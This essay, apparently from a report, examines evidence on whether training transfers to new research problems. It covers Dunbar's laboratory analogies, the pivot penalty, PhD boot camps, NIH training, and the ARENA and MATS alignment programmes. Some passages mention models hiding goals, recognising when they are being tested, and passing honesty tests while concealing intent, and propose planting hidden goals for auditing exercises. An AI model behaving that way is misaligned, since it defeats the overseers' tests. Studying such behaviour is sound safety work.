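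### Analogies in the laboratory

Popular accounts of scientific creativity favour distant analogies, such as Ernest Rutherford's supposed comparison of the atom to the solar system. Kevin Dunbar looked for such analogies in real research. For *How scientists think*, he spent a year in four leading molecular biology laboratories, interviewing scientists and recording their weekly meetings. He relied on the recordings because scientists often couldn't remember later how they had arrived at an idea.

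Dunbar then examined 16 of the meetings, four from each laboratory, and found 99 analogies. He counted a comparison only if the speaker used it to explain something or change an idea, not if they merely noted a similarity. He sorted the analogies by distance. The nearest were within a single organism, as when a scientist used HIV's behavior in the body to work out how to build a laboratory version. Others linked two organisms, such as the Ebola and herpes viruses. The most distant, only two of the 99, came from outside biology.

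These scientists therefore mostly used what they knew about biology to solve problems in biology. Dunbar and Blanchette report in *The in vivo/in vitro approach to cognition* that the scientists often drew analogies based on structural rather than superficial similarities, unlike people in many laboratory experiments on analogy. One likely reason is that a biologist already knows which features of a virus matter. The paper also reports that the kind of analogy the scientists used changed with their goals.

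Biologists' heavy use of analogies from biology suggests that someone who wants useful analogies for a research problem should learn a lot about closely related problems. For alignment trainees, that would mean knowing many cases of how models have behaved in training and testing. It doesn't show that near analogies work better, because biologists know far more about biology than about anything else and would probably use it most even if distant analogies were equally good. A count of the analogies recorded on tape also leaves out useful ones that nobody in the room thought of, such as a method from another field that would have solved the problem.

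### The pivot penalty

If scientists depend so much on knowledge of their own area, their work should suffer when they leave it. Ryan Hill and colleagues tested this with millions of papers and patents in *The pivot penalty in research* (*Nature*, 2025) and found that the further researchers move from their earlier work, the less impact the new work tends to have.

To measure how far a researcher has moved, they compared the journals that a new paper cites with the journals that the researcher's papers cited over the previous three years:

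Pivot size = 1 − (**p** · **n**) / (|**p**| × |**n**|)

Here **p** is a list of how often the previous papers cited each journal, and **n** is the corresponding list for the new paper. The fraction is the cosine similarity of the two lists, which is 1 when they have the same proportions and 0 when they have no journal in common. Suppose a researcher's earlier papers cited journals A and B ten times each, and the new paper cites B and C ten times each. The similarity is 100/200, so the pivot size is 0.5. For patents, the measure uses technology categories instead of journals.

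The main measure of impact was whether a paper was among the most-cited 5 per cent in its field and year. About 7 per cent of the papers closest to their authors' earlier work reached this level, compared with about 2 per cent of those furthest from it. This decline in impact with distance appeared in nearly every field and has grown over the past five decades.

The penalty remained when Hill and colleagues compared papers by the same person, so it can't be explained by less able researchers changing topic more often. But people might move at a bad time, for instance when they are running out of ideas, so Hill and colleagues also looked at researchers who moved because of events they hadn't planned. When a journal retracts a paper, people who have been building on it have a reason to move, even though they did nothing wrong. The COVID-19 pandemic drew researchers towards a new subject. The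 penalty appeared in both cases. COVID papers attracted many citations on average, but fewer when the subject was further from their authors' earlier work.

Losing reputation or an audience may contribute to the penalty for changing topics, but the two probably don't explain all of it. A researcher who is well known in one field may be a stranger in another. People at the start of their careers should lose little this way, as they have little reputation to leave behind, yet the penalty appeared at every career stage. Researchers may also lose an audience if the people who usually cite them don't read papers on the new topic. That wouldn't easily explain why patents further from an inventor's earlier work had less market impact, or why work further from a researcher's earlier topics was less likely to get published, although reputation may influence editors and reviewers.

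In *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), an unnamed reviewer of an earlier version praised the data and the breadth of the method but raised other possible explanations, including the timing of rewards and changes in what journals prefer. The reviewer also questioned measuring distance by journals rather than fields. An alignment researcher who moves from toy networks to auditing frontier models might keep citing the same conferences, in which case this measure would record a small pivot despite a large change in the work.

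The pivot penalty is compatible with transfer between fields. Hill and colleagues compared researchers who had changed fields with researchers who had stayed, including the same people at other times. A test of transfer would compare an experienced researcher who is new to a field with a complete beginner in that field. The experienced researcher could do much better than the beginner and still do worse than in their old field. Citations to one paper are also a poor measure of how quickly its author is learning, since the third paper on a new topic may be much better than the first.

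### Why success after training is weak evidence

Training programmes often cite what their graduates went on to do as evidence that they work. Suppose a research fellowship has 200 applicants and admits the strongest 20. Three years later, 12 of the 20 (60 per cent) are doing good work on new problems, compared with 18 of the 180 it turned down (10 per cent). Selection could explain most of this difference. If 11 of the 20 would have succeeded without the fellowship, it helped only one person.

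A programme may help its graduates even if they don't use what it taught them. A month of exercises might lead to a first job, where the graduate spends three years reading, running experiments and hearing colleagues' criticisms of those experiments. Able people learn a great deal in that time. Even without the exercises, they might have learned anything useful in them within their first few weeks at work, much as Barlow's untrained pupils caught up with the trained ones within a year.

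Selection can also hide a benefit. If a department sends its least prepared students on a summer course, the course may look useless because those students started behind.

### Boot camps for doctoral students

Many American universities give new doctoral students short, intensive courses in research skills, which students tend to like. Feldon, Jeong and colleagues (2017), in *Null effects of boot camps and short-format training for PhD students*, followed 294 life sciences students at 53 institutions for two years. Forty-eight of them had attended either a boot camp, typically lasting two days to two weeks, or a summer "bridge" programme of four to eight weeks.

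The students submitted a research proposal or report they had written alone before starting the doctorate, and another at the end of each of the first two years. Without knowing who had written them, two biologists scored each one on skills such as framing a testable hypothesis, choosing controls and considering other interpretations of the data. Feldon and colleagues also counted publications and asked students about their confidence, their supervisors and their sense of belonging.

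The study made 115 comparisons between students who had attended a course and students who had not. If the courses made no difference, about six comparisons, on average, would reach the usual level of statistical significance by chance. Two did in one version of the analysis and four in another, all in favour of the students who had not attended. None remained significant after correction for the number of comparisons. The study found no detectable benefit even in data analysis and experimental design, which were among the skills the courses most often taught.

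Students were not randomly assigned to the courses, but Feldon and colleagues adjusted for gender and, in some analyses, for ethnicity, international status and earlier research experience. They could also compare students' later writing with their writing from before the doctorate. This makes it less likely that the courses worked but the benefit was hidden because they attracted weaker students. But with only 48 participants, spread over many courses, the study could easily have missed an average benefit of 0.2 standard deviations. The measures may also have missed what some students learned. Twenty-three of them had been taught computer programming, but neither the scoring scheme nor the confidence questionnaire had an item on it. The result puzzled people who run short courses, according to *When Do Workshops Work?* (Word, 2017), a reply written on behalf of several of them.

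Feldon and colleagues offer two explanations for the lack of benefit. The first is the spacing effect, because a course taught in a few days gives students little chance to forget and relearn. In an earlier study, students who took a statistics course over six months understood the material better than students who covered it in eight weeks. The second explanation is that students may not be ready. In other research, graduate students improved little at experimental design and data analysis until they could use the literature and form a testable hypothesis. A short course in design may therefore come before students have a research question to apply it to.

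### Teaching as practice in research

Teaching, a longer and less direct kind of practice, had better results. Many graduate students in science teach as well as do research, and supervisors often regard the teaching as a distraction. *Graduate Students' Teaching Experiences Improve Their Methodological Research Skills* (Feldon, Peugh and colleagues, 2011) compared 49 students who taught and did research with 46 who only did research. All were in the first three years of a graduate degree at one of three universities. Each student wrote a research proposal in the autumn and submitted a revised version in the spring, and at least two raters scored each version on ten skills.

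The students who also taught improved more at two of the ten skills, writing testable hypotheses and designing experiments. The article reports effect sizes for these gains of 0.40 and 0.48 in the text but 0.58 and 0.63 in the graph captions, and the benefit is moderate by either set. The other skills showed no reliable difference, so the students who taught hadn't simply become better writers.

Feldon and colleagues think teaching helped because it gave students more practice in research design than research did. A new research assistant usually joins a project after someone else has chosen the question and the method, perhaps in a grant proposal. A teacher whose pupils are planning their own investigations has to think through many designs in a year and explain what is wrong with them. If this explanation is right, an alignment trainee could learn more about design by criticising twenty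 proposed experiments than by carrying out one that a mentor has planned.

These students weren't randomly assigned either. The analysis adjusted for their research experience, their scores on two tests of scientific reasoning and the quality of their first proposal. These adjustments account for differences in initial skill, but not for differences in how fast students would have improved anyway. For example, a department might give teaching posts to students who are good at explaining things, and those students might also gain more from a year of graduate school.

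### Doctors at the National Institutes of Health

The best attempt to separate the effects of training from those of selection is based on American doctors during the Vietnam War. They could meet their military obligation by spending two or three years in the Associate Training Program at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research centre. Participants worked under established scientists and could take evening courses in basic science. Because the alternative was military service, many doctors applied who might otherwise never have considered research.

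*Long-term Effects from Early Exposure to Research* (Azoulay, Greenblatt and Heggeness, 2019) compares 1,929 men who attended the programme with 1,146 who reached the interview stage but did not attend. All had applied between 1965 and 1975. The comparison became possible in 2015, when an archivist found the unsuccessful candidates' index cards, which everyone had believed lost. The table gives unadjusted averages or percentages for each group.

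| Career outcome | Attended | Interviewed but did not attend |
|---|---|---|
| First job after training was in research | 69% | 46% |
| Publications | 77.7 | 37.2 |
| Patents | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| NIH grants | $11.3 million | $4.0 million |
| Nobel Prizes in the group | 7 | 0 |

The people turned down at interview are a much better comparison group than doctors in general, because they too had applied and passed a first screening. The final choice also depended partly on luck, because few candidates had done any research and selectors found it very hard to tell who would become a good scientist. Harold Varmus, who later won a Nobel Prize, thought he got his place largely because he had studied literature and his interviewer's wife, a poet, had complained that her husband's colleagues seldom talked about books.

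But attendance wasn't random. Attendees were more likely to have a PhD, to have graduated from a leading medical school and to belong to an honours society. They had also applied to more NIH institutes, which may be a sign of greater interest in research. After adjusting for differences visible at the time of application, Azoulay and colleagues found that attendees still had many more publications, citations and grants. They also found that attendees went on to train more successful researchers. The adjustment can't remove differences that interviewers noticed but nobody recorded.

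Even if the programme caused much of the gap, it is hard to say how much of that was transfer. Part of the difference in publications arose because the programme led more people into research jobs, and a doctor who works in a laboratory will publish more than an equally skilled one who sees patients all day. The programme also gave participants contacts with many of the country's leading medical scientists. And many people in the comparison group learned to do research elsewhere.

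The best sign of transfer is Azoulay and colleagues' finding that alumni kept the NIH's style of research long after they had left. The NIH put its laboratories next to its wards and encouraged doctors to take questions from patients to the laboratory and bring the answers back. Alumni seem to have kept this way of finding questions, a part of research judgement that neither Schunn and Anderson's task nor the scoring of proposals was designed to test. However, some may have stayed with the diseases and methods they had studied at the NIH, which would not require transfer to a new problem.

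A fellowship with more good applicants than places could avoid selection bias by choosing at random among those it considers qualified. Some months later, it could give everyone in the lottery the same unfamiliar research problem, with time to read and run experiments, and have the results scored by people who don't know who attended. None of these studies combined a lottery with such a test. Publications and jobs would still be worth recording, but scores on the new problem would be a much better measure of what people had carried over.

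## What alignment training programmes teach and measure

No programme that trains alignment researchers seems to have published the results of such a lottery. The programmes do publish what trainees do, how trainees rate themselves and where they later work. Two of the best documented are ARENA (the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator), a short course built around exercises, and MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security), a fellowship for doing research under a mentor.

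### Five weeks of exercises

ARENA held its eighth course in London from 25 May to 26 June 2026. Of 571 applicants, 26 finished the course. Twelve of them had a doctorate or were working towards one, and eight had already worked or done research in AI safety.

The optional first week covered the basics of neural networks. In the second, participants built transformers and repeated well-known experiments in mechanistic interpretability, the study of what the parts of a model do. The third week was on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, and the fourth was on designing tests of what language models can and will do. On most days participants heard a lecture, then worked through exercises in pairs, calling a teaching assistant when they got stuck. In the last week they worked on a project of their own and heard talks about careers.

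The two ARENA courses before it also lasted five weeks and were about the same size, with 27 participants in September and October 2025 and 29 in January and February 2026.

Participants in the eighth course rated their own skill or confidence out of 10 before and after it.

| Skill | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic interpretability as a whole | 3.7 | 6.3 |
| Finding the components of a model that carry out a task | 4.3 | 7.9 |
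| Reinforcement learning as a whole | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| Building an agent with PPO, a common learning algorithm | 2.9 | 7.6 |
| Testing language models as a whole | 3.7 | 7.3 |
| Designing a test for a language model | 5.0 | 8.1 |

These ratings suggest that people learned what they practised, which is source-task learning rather than transfer. In interpretability and reinforcement learning, they gained more confidence in specific tasks than in the field as a whole. Some later said they had underrated themselves at the start, which would make the gains look larger than they were.

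The course may also save time. Participants guessed that learning its four weeks of material on their own would have taken 9.6 weeks. Their guesses by subject ranged from 3.3 weeks for reinforcement learning to 1.3 for testing language models. Several people complained that the exercises on testing language models gave less immediate feedback, and some wanted clearer guidance on what separates a strong test from a weak one. Researchers have to work that out for themselves, so this week may have been the most like research even though it was the least polished.

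Six participants thought the course was too short, mostly because they wanted time to go back over the material. A slower course would give them that time, and might also let them benefit from the spacing effect. The Technical Alignment Research Accelerator (TARA), described in *Widening AI Safety's Talent Pipeline*, runs part-time for 14 weeks, for people who can't leave a job or family to study abroad.

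The final project is the closest ARENA comes to testing transfer, because participants have to choose a question and decide which of their new tools to use. After the second course, O'Rourke and McDougall wrote in *ARENA 2.0* that they wanted to score these projects on qualities such as originality and depth of understanding, so that they could rely less on participants' self-reports. ARENA's 2026 results still come mostly from surveys.

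### Months of mentored research

MATS took 120 fellows and 100 mentors in summer 2026, its largest cohort up to then, according to MATS's *Summer 2026*. According to MATS's *Autumn 2026*, the next cohort ran for ten weeks, from 28 September to 4 December. Fellows work full-time on a research project, in areas from interpretability to biosecurity. They meet their mentor for at least an hour in most weeks, and a research manager helps them plan and get past obstacles. Halfway through they usually write a research plan, and at the end they present their results. Fellows who do well can apply to continue for another 6 to 12 months, and about 80 per cent of recent applicants succeeded.

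How much practice MATS fellows get at choosing a research question depends on their mentor. In one cybersecurity group, the mentors set the direction and fellows decide how to pursue it. In a group led by Anthropic researchers, mentors pitch projects and fellows spend about a week trying some out before stating their preferences. Other mentors welcome fellows' own ideas. A fellow could therefore finish MATS with a good paper but little experience of deciding what to study. Feldon and colleagues suspected the same gap in new research assistants.

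MATS fellows practise something much closer to their later work than ARENA participants do, so they should need less transfer. A fellow who stays with the same mentor and topic after the fellowship may need hardly any.

### Jobs, papers and what alumni credit

Both programmes publish encouraging results, but neither compares its participants with similar people who didn't attend.

| Published result | What it is evidence of |
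|---|---|
| ARENA: 6 of 26 finishers had a full-time AI safety job lined up | Selection, because all six had their offers before the course began |
| ARENA: 2 others were in a hiring process that came about through being there | Access to a network |
| MATS: 75% of alumni from before 2026 work in the field | Selection, network and training together |
| MATS: more than 215 publications in four years | Selection, and access to mentors, computing power and paid research time |
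| MATS: mentors' ratings of fellows average about 7 out of 10 | Performance on a mentored project, with no earlier rating to compare it with |

MATS itself reported the figures for its fellows' jobs and publications. Publications are the hardest to interpret, since a paper written during the fellowship is part of the practice. A later paper on a new topic, written without the mentor, would be better evidence of transfer, but the total counts both kinds of paper together.

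Participants' answers suggest that skill is only part of what they gain. When ARENA asked for the most valuable thing people had taken from the course, 18 of the 26 mentioned technical skills or knowledge and 12 mentioned personal connections. In a 2025 MATS survey of 123 respondents, 32 credited the fellowship with improving their research or technical skill, 30 with a stronger résumé, 24 with professional connections and 21 with a reference from their mentor. A résumé, a contact or a reference can get someone a job without making them better at research. The answers to both questions are opinions from people who chose to reply, and MATS warns that successful alumni were more likely to do so.

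### Small tests and later research

MATS has also compared applicants' results on short tests with mentors' later ratings of their research. This comparison bears on whether skill at small, checkable tasks correlates with skill at research, but it isn't a study of transfer, because nobody trained the applicants for the tests.

MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* found that applicants' scores on a standard coding test predicted who got in. A randomly chosen accepted applicant had a 70 to 78 per cent chance of having outscored a randomly chosen rejected one. But among fellows in three cohorts, higher coding scores did not go with higher ratings from mentors (the correlations were −0.11, −0.18 and 0.02).

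Coding may still be useful in research. Mentors rated only the applicants who were accepted, and those with weak coding scores probably needed some other strength to get in. That strength may have hidden the benefit of coding in the ratings. The cohorts were also small, with 57 to 71 fellows in each comparison.

The ratings are a crude measure. Mentors score fellows on skill in their field, how well they carry out research, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to its aims. MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* found that the four scores rise and fall together, so they mostly reflect one overall impression. In MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, application data explained 8, 34 and 26 per cent of the variation in ratings in three cohorts. The rest may come from the project, how well mentor and fellow get along, or noise in the ratings.

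For summer 2026, MATS tried to test research judgement directly by asking some applicants to evaluate an imaginary research direction involving nanobots. According to MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?*, 393 people took the test. Mentors wanted 47 per cent of those in the top band and 12 per cent of those in the below-expectations band. Scores barely correlated (0.03) with MATS's overall application scores, so the test seems to measure something different. However, some mentors may have seen the results before ranking people, and the analysis came too early to compare scores with fellows' performance. An unfamiliar scenario like this could also be used to test transfer if people took different versions before and after training.

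### Comparing fellows with near misses

In *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (2026), Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist from outside the field, reviewed the evidence from 17 programmes, including ARENA and MATS. The review found that none had published results for a comparison group or followed up the applicants it rejected. Only two gave the response rate for the survey behind their results.

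AI Safety Camp, one of the less well-funded programmes, was the exception in commissioning an outside assessment and publishing all of it. The assessors warned that the camp attracts people already interested in AI safety, so those who seem to have entered the field through it might have done so anyway. Thomas-Walters makes a similar point about MATS, where 30 per cent of surveyed alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend.

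Thomas-Walters proposes comparing applicants just above and just below the admission cutoff, a method called regression discontinuity. Suppose a programme admits everyone who scores at least 70. Applicants who score 69 and 71 are probably about equally able. If 60 per cent of those just above the cutoff work in AI safety 18 months later, compared with 45 per cent of those just below, the programme is a likely cause of the 15-point gap. Many programmes already have the scores, and could find much of the career information online without another survey.

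Each cohort has only a few applicants near the admission cutoff, so several programmes would have to pool their data. The result would also apply only to borderline applicants, and the strongest ones might gain more or less. A difference in employment between admitted and rejected applicants would still reflect contacts and reputation as well as skill. Testing both groups on a new research problem would help separate these effects.

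Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS, replied that its main goal is to get talented people into AI safety careers faster, including people who would have got there anyway. That is a reasonable goal, and a near-miss comparison could test it by measuring how long each group took to find a first job. Kidd also worried that choosing fellows at random would waste mentors' time when very capable AI may arrive soon. But the near-miss comparison uses decisions that programmes have already made, so no mentor would have to take a weaker fellow.

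### Training problem-solving directly

Some people have tried to train the thinking behind research instead of the tools. In 2024 Raymond Arnold spent six weeks developing exercises for people working on risks from AI, and described them in *Rationality Research Report* (Arnold, 2024). Arnold wanted people to get better at handling confusing problems in general, including choosing which kind of alignment research to do.

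Arnold's method alternates two kinds of session. In the first, people spend about three hours on a hard problem with a definite answer, then consider which of their strategies worked. The problems come from fields as different as possible, so that people can't succeed by learning one subject. They have included physics puzzles, a puzzle video game, and finding a bug in a small program without running it. In the second, people apply the same strategies to their own work. For example, they write down their goals, make at least five plans for reaching them, list each plan's assumptions, and roughly estimate its value before choosing one.

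Arnold ran a one-day workshop based on the physics puzzles, then held individual sessions on planning and anticipating surprises with three MATS fellows. The report's only measure of progress is Arnold's impression of having become noticeably better at physics puzzles after 40 hours of practice over two weeks. There are no scores for the fellows and no comparison group, so the exercises remain untested as a way to improve research. Arnold described a suitable test, made up of hours-long problems from several fields, and wanted other people to write some of the questions so that the training couldn't gradually become preparation for them. People disagree about whether such training could work at all.

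Richard Ngo's *Alignment research exercises* (2022) stays closer to alignment. It lists a few dozen problems, rated from one to three stars for difficulty, and some are open research questions. One is to work out how to tell whether a network trained to lose some trait has lost it or has kept it in a form that is harder to detect. A company must answer a similar question when it suspects that a model has a hidden goal. Other problems are about evolution or economics, such as why most species have roughly equal numbers of males and females.

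Ngo hadn't solved all the problems and was unsure how valuable some of them were, and so asked readers to keep considering "is this actually useful? Why or why not?" as they worked. Exercises with a single right answer rarely give this kind of practice in research judgement. But Ngo gave no results from anyone who had worked through the list, and learners may not be able to tell whether their answers are good. One reader couldn't see how a linked answer was relevant to its question.

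### What research leads look for

Mentors' views on what makes a good alignment researcher are opinions based on the people they have worked with. Arthur Conmy, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, tells MATS applicants that working fast is highly important and that a good sense of which step to take next is also valuable. Conmy finds it easier to steer a fellow's project than to teach someone to work fast from scratch. This is a reason to select for speed, but it also means a fellow can do well at MATS while the mentor supplies much of the judgement.

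A mentor in agent foundations, the mathematical theory of goal-directed systems, thinks a fellow's suitability is roughly philosophical skill multiplied by mathematical skill. A mathematician with no philosophical skill can prove theorems but may struggle to see which ones are worth proving. The mentors of one MATS biosecurity group care most about whether someone keeps finding new angles on a problem, including by calling experts and building prototypes.

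Arnold suspects that senior researchers already know most of the general advice about research but often forget to use it. In Arnold's view, they drift towards fun problems and don't work early enough on the uncertain part that could make the project fail. A commenter on Arnold's report gave more credit to luck, arguing that most discoverers happened to be interested in the right thing at the right time.

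Research leads may also find it hard to recognise promise early. Thomas-Walters cites a senior researcher who looked back on 60 junior AI safety researchers and compared first impressions with later ones. The average rating on a ten-point scale barely changed, but individual changes had a standard deviation of 1.37 points. The senior researcher had at first thought one of the two who turned out strongest was somewhat above average and the other was below average.

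## What transfer research predicts for alignment exercises

Nobody has measured how much toy alignment exercises help people with unsolved alignment problems. Research on other tasks can suggest what to expect, but only one skill at a time, because some skills transfer much better than others. For example, the learner who reverse-engineered small transformers now has to decide whether a company's frontier model has a hidden goal, which involves running code, designing controlled experiments, recognising known kinds of failure, choosing which questions matter, judging ambiguous evidence and acting under pressure.

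### Predictions for each part of the work

The table predicts how much ordinary exercises would help with each part. All the predictions are extrapolated from studies of other people doing other tasks, and the sizes of the predicted benefits are rough judgements.

| Part of the work | What could carry it over | Extrapolated transfer | How directly the evidence applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running code and tools | Shared production rules | Large: over half the possible time saving, if the tools are similar | Fairly directly, from text editors and programming |
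| Designing a controlled experiment | A general rule about fair comparisons | Moderate (0.3 to 0.6) when someone asks for an experiment, less when nobody does | Partly, mostly from pupils and students |
| Recognising a known kind of failure | A schema | Almost none from one example, possibly large from several compared with care | Partly, from short puzzles |
| Choosing which question matters | Knowledge of the field, habits learned from a mentor | Almost none, because the exercise supplies the question | Barely |
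| Judging ambiguous evidence | Statistical rules, familiarity with rival explanations | Small, and possibly negative | Partly, from graduate students and a business case |
| Deciding under pressure | Practice under stress | None, unless the exercises include pressure | Weakly, from short laboratory and flying tasks |

The prediction about tools is the safest. Students who switched between similar text editors kept nearly all the benefit of their practice. When they switched to a very different editor, they still kept more than half of the benefit in planning time. Moving to a frontier model may be more like switching to a very different editor, because the model runs on many machines at once and has far too many components to disable one by one.

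For controlled experiments, the upper figure comes from studies of teaching people to change one thing at a time. The lower figure accounts for the many alignment trainees who have research training and can presumably already run a fair comparison. Schunn and Anderson's study also suggests a limit, because psychologists working outside their specialty designed sound experiments but often not the most informative ones.

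Whether people recognise a familiar failure in a new setting depends heavily on how they practised. Suppose a trainee doing an exercise on clock arithmetic learns that an explanation passed a test that a rival explanation would also have passed. Later, a frontier model passes an honesty test that it would also have passed if it were hiding something. Trusting the result would be the same mistake in both cases, but the subject has changed. In the tumour experiments, reading two stories barely helped people once the setting changed, but carefully comparing three usually led them to the solution. It seems reasonable to expect a similar contrast in alignment exercises, though a trainee who knows little about deceptive models may miss the shared structure even after comparing several cases.

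There is very little evidence on choosing research questions. Doctors who trained at the National Institutes of Health seem to have kept its way of finding them, but they had spent two or three years working beside established scientists. Trainees who spend a few weeks on exercises with ready-made questions get no comparable experience.

Judging evidence is the skill that exercises could plausibly make worse. Training in statistics and in considering rival explanations has helped people reason about unfamiliar cases, but trainees who are used to finding tidy algorithms in practice networks may expect to find similarly tidy ones in a frontier model.

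These predictions don't combine into a single figure for the whole problem, because running code faster doesn't help someone reach the right answer if they are asking the wrong question.

### How to change the exercises

In an ordinary exercise, an instructor might give trainees one small network, tell them to disable its components one at a time, and let them look at the answer whenever they like. The same research suggests several changes to this exercise, which are also extrapolations.

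Trainees could get three networks that all add hours correctly on the usual test. One has learned clock arithmetic, one has memorised every sum, and one uses a shortcut that fails on other sums. The trainees would work out what each network does, then write down which test would have misled them about all three, and why. This would make them compare the networks, and comparing examples helped people recognise the fortress problem in a new form.

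Good cases may be hard to find. *Transfer Learning in Humans* describes a method from *Accelerated Expertise*, a 2014 book by Robert Hoffman and colleagues about training military recruits quickly. Trainers interview experts, build a library of difficult cases from the interviews, and turn the cases into simulations. Alignment trainers could ask experienced researchers about wrong explanations they believed for weeks. The method works less well for problems that have no experts yet.

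Exercise sheets shouldn't name the technique to use. If trainees practise one method all morning, they never have to work out when to use it. *Transfer Learning in Humans* reports that mixing different kinds of mathematics problems helped students tell them apart and choose the right formula. An alignment course could mix its problems too, and include some networks on which the favourite technique gives misleading results and some with nothing interesting to find.

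Trainees also need to make mistakes and find out about them. They could write down a prediction before each experiment and hand in a complete explanation before seeing the answer, then check whether they were right and compare their reasoning with an expert's. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested how well experts and AI models choose machine learning experiments. In the runs they reviewed, the most successful experts began by measuring how much a result varied when they repeated the same training run, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. An exercise could reward this habit by including a few apparent improvements that are only noise.

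Later exercises should make the same demands as real work, even if they look different. Instructors could plant a hidden goal in some medium-sized models and leave others alone, then give a team a week to recommend whether to release one. Someone could play a manager who wants to release it. Because the instructors know which models have the hidden goal, they could give the team feedback that people making this decision normally don't get.

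The test should be given weeks after the course, by someone who doesn't mention the course. Transfer that looks complete on the first day can shrink within two weeks, as it did for Fong and Nisbett's students.

Trainees may not enjoy these changes. People in error management training did no better than others during practice, and several ARENA participants complained about the week with the least immediate feedback. A programme that relies on satisfaction surveys could remove the exercises that help most.

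### Exercises or the real problem

Instead of doing exercises, trainees could spend the same hours on the real problem, which needs no transfer. The transfer effectiveness ratio from aviation can be used to compare the two options. Suppose a trainee would need 400 hours of research on frontier models to become competent at auditing them, and that 40 hours of exercises would reduce this to 340. The ratio is 60/40, or 1.5, so each hour of exercises replaces an hour and a half of research. If another 40 hours of exercises would reduce the research needed only to 320 hours, the ratio for those additional exercises is 0.5.

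If an hour of exercises costs the same as an hour of research, the trainee should stop the exercises after the first 40 hours. If an hour of research costs three times as much, counting the mentor and the computing power, an hour of exercises has to save only 20 minutes of research, so the second 40 hours are worth doing too.

Povenmire and Roscoe's student pilots achieved a ratio above 1 in their first three hours on the ground trainer. Practice tasks can include more feedback than real ones. A research project may take months to produce one ambiguous result, and in that time someone could finish twenty exercises and find out where each explanation went wrong. But a project gives practice in choosing questions and may produce something other researchers can use.

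If this extends to alignment training, exercises should at first be a better use of time than research, because trainees are still learning to use tools, make fair comparisons and recognize common failures. Research should become the better use of time fairly soon, but nobody can calculate when, since alignment auditing has no agreed standard of competence.

Spending a few days on the real problem before starting the exercises might also help, much as trying to invent a method prepared pupils to learn from a worked example. A trainee who has already failed to tell whether a model has a hidden goal would have a reason to care what each exercise teaches.

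### The debate over general habits

Raymond Arnold's problem-solving workshops use physics puzzles and video games, so they rely on much farther transfer. In 2024, Arnold commissioned *Transfer Learning in Humans* from a researcher who writes as niplav. After about 20 hours of reading, niplav concluded that far transfer is difficult to achieve, and that the most promising ways to achieve it are to make many mistakes during training and to take long courses.

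One of the long courses taught decision-making to Venezuelan pupils four days a week for a year. In a 1986 study of 895 pupils, those who took the course scored higher on three tests of general ability than pupils who took another course, with effect sizes of 0.35, 0.43 and 0.11. These effects are respectable for a group that size, but niplav couldn't tell what the other course had taught. A year of lessons is also much more than any alignment workshop provides.

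Arnold replies that hardly anyone has run the experiments most likely to succeed, partly because they would be expensive. Arnold compares habits such as keeping more than one hypothesis in mind, or noticing that you're avoiding an inconvenient thought, to arithmetic, which you can use wherever there is something to calculate, provided you also practise noticing when there is. Learning arithmetic won't make you better at unrelated skills, and Arnold doesn't claim that practice strengthens the mind in general.

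Critics answer that real work trains these habits too. One compared separate practice to lifting weights, which makes sense for people whose jobs don't use those muscles, while others may as well get strong on the job. That critic made an exception for work with poor feedback, which includes much of alignment research. But another asked how anyone would know that the training had helped with such work. A third doubted that the general part of a habit helps much, because "break the problem into parts" produces too many options unless you already know which parts matter in the field.

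The failures of working-memory training don't count against Arnold's habits, but the third critic's objection is harder to answer. Looking for a second hypothesis only helps if you think of a good one. If a model behaves well in every test, the useful rival explanation is that it recognises when it is being tested, and people are more likely to think of this if they have seen models do it. General practice might remind a researcher to look for a rival explanation, but they would need knowledge of the field to come up with it.

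Trainers can partly solve the feedback problem by testing people on unfamiliar problems whose answers someone knows, such as models with planted goals. Success would show that the habits transfer to new problems with known answers, but trainers would still have to extrapolate to problems whose answers nobody knows.

### When AI agents write the code

AI agents increasingly supply the skill most likely to transfer. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the work of building a frontier model into research and engineering, where engineering includes writing code and overseeing training. Agents have taken over much of the engineering. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Anthropic produces code with its model Claude so quickly that human review has become the bottleneck. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving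 AI* reports that OpenAI has built what it calls an automated research intern. Under human direction, the system can carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher several days.

The same amount of transfer to coding saves a researcher less time if an agent does most of the coding. Suppose an audit takes 200 hours, including 80 spent writing and running code, and exercises cut the coding time by a quarter. The researcher saves 20 hours, or 10 per cent of the audit. If an agent does three-quarters of the coding, the researcher has only 20 hours of it left, and the audit takes 140 hours. The same training then saves 5 hours, or less than 4 per cent.

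Skill at designing experiments may be losing value too, at least when the goal is clear. In TasteVal, the best model reached the same result as the best human expert with less than half the computing time. But the experts were better at judging whether a result was meaningful. One of the leading models rarely repeated an experiment to check for noise, and it often bundled several training runs into one experiment, whereas people typically changed one thing at a time.

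If this pattern holds, trainees should spend less time typing code and more time checking an agent's work. For example, they could read an agent's report of ten experiments, one with a data leak and another with a lucky result, and decide which conclusions to trust. Researchers would spend more of their time choosing questions and judging ambiguous evidence, the parts of the job for which the case for transfer is weakest.

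### Learning with an AI assistant

Trainees can also use AI to complete the exercises. Shen and Tamkin tested how this affects learning in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), a study they ran through Anthropic's fellowship programme. They recruited 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once, and gave a randomly chosen half an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, then took a quiz without AI.

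Participants with the assistant scored an average of 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, an effect size of 0.74, and weren't reliably faster at the tasks. The gap was widest on debugging questions. Participants without the assistant had run into more errors and had to fix them, which is probably how they learned. This matters for anyone who expects to supervise agents, because debugging is the skill a supervisor needs.

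Quiz scores seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. Those who relied on it to write or debug their code averaged less than 40 per cent. Those who asked only about concepts, or asked it to explain the code it had written, averaged at least 65 per cent. But the groups had two to seven members each, and people chose their own approach, so the higher scorers may have been keener learners who asked better questions.

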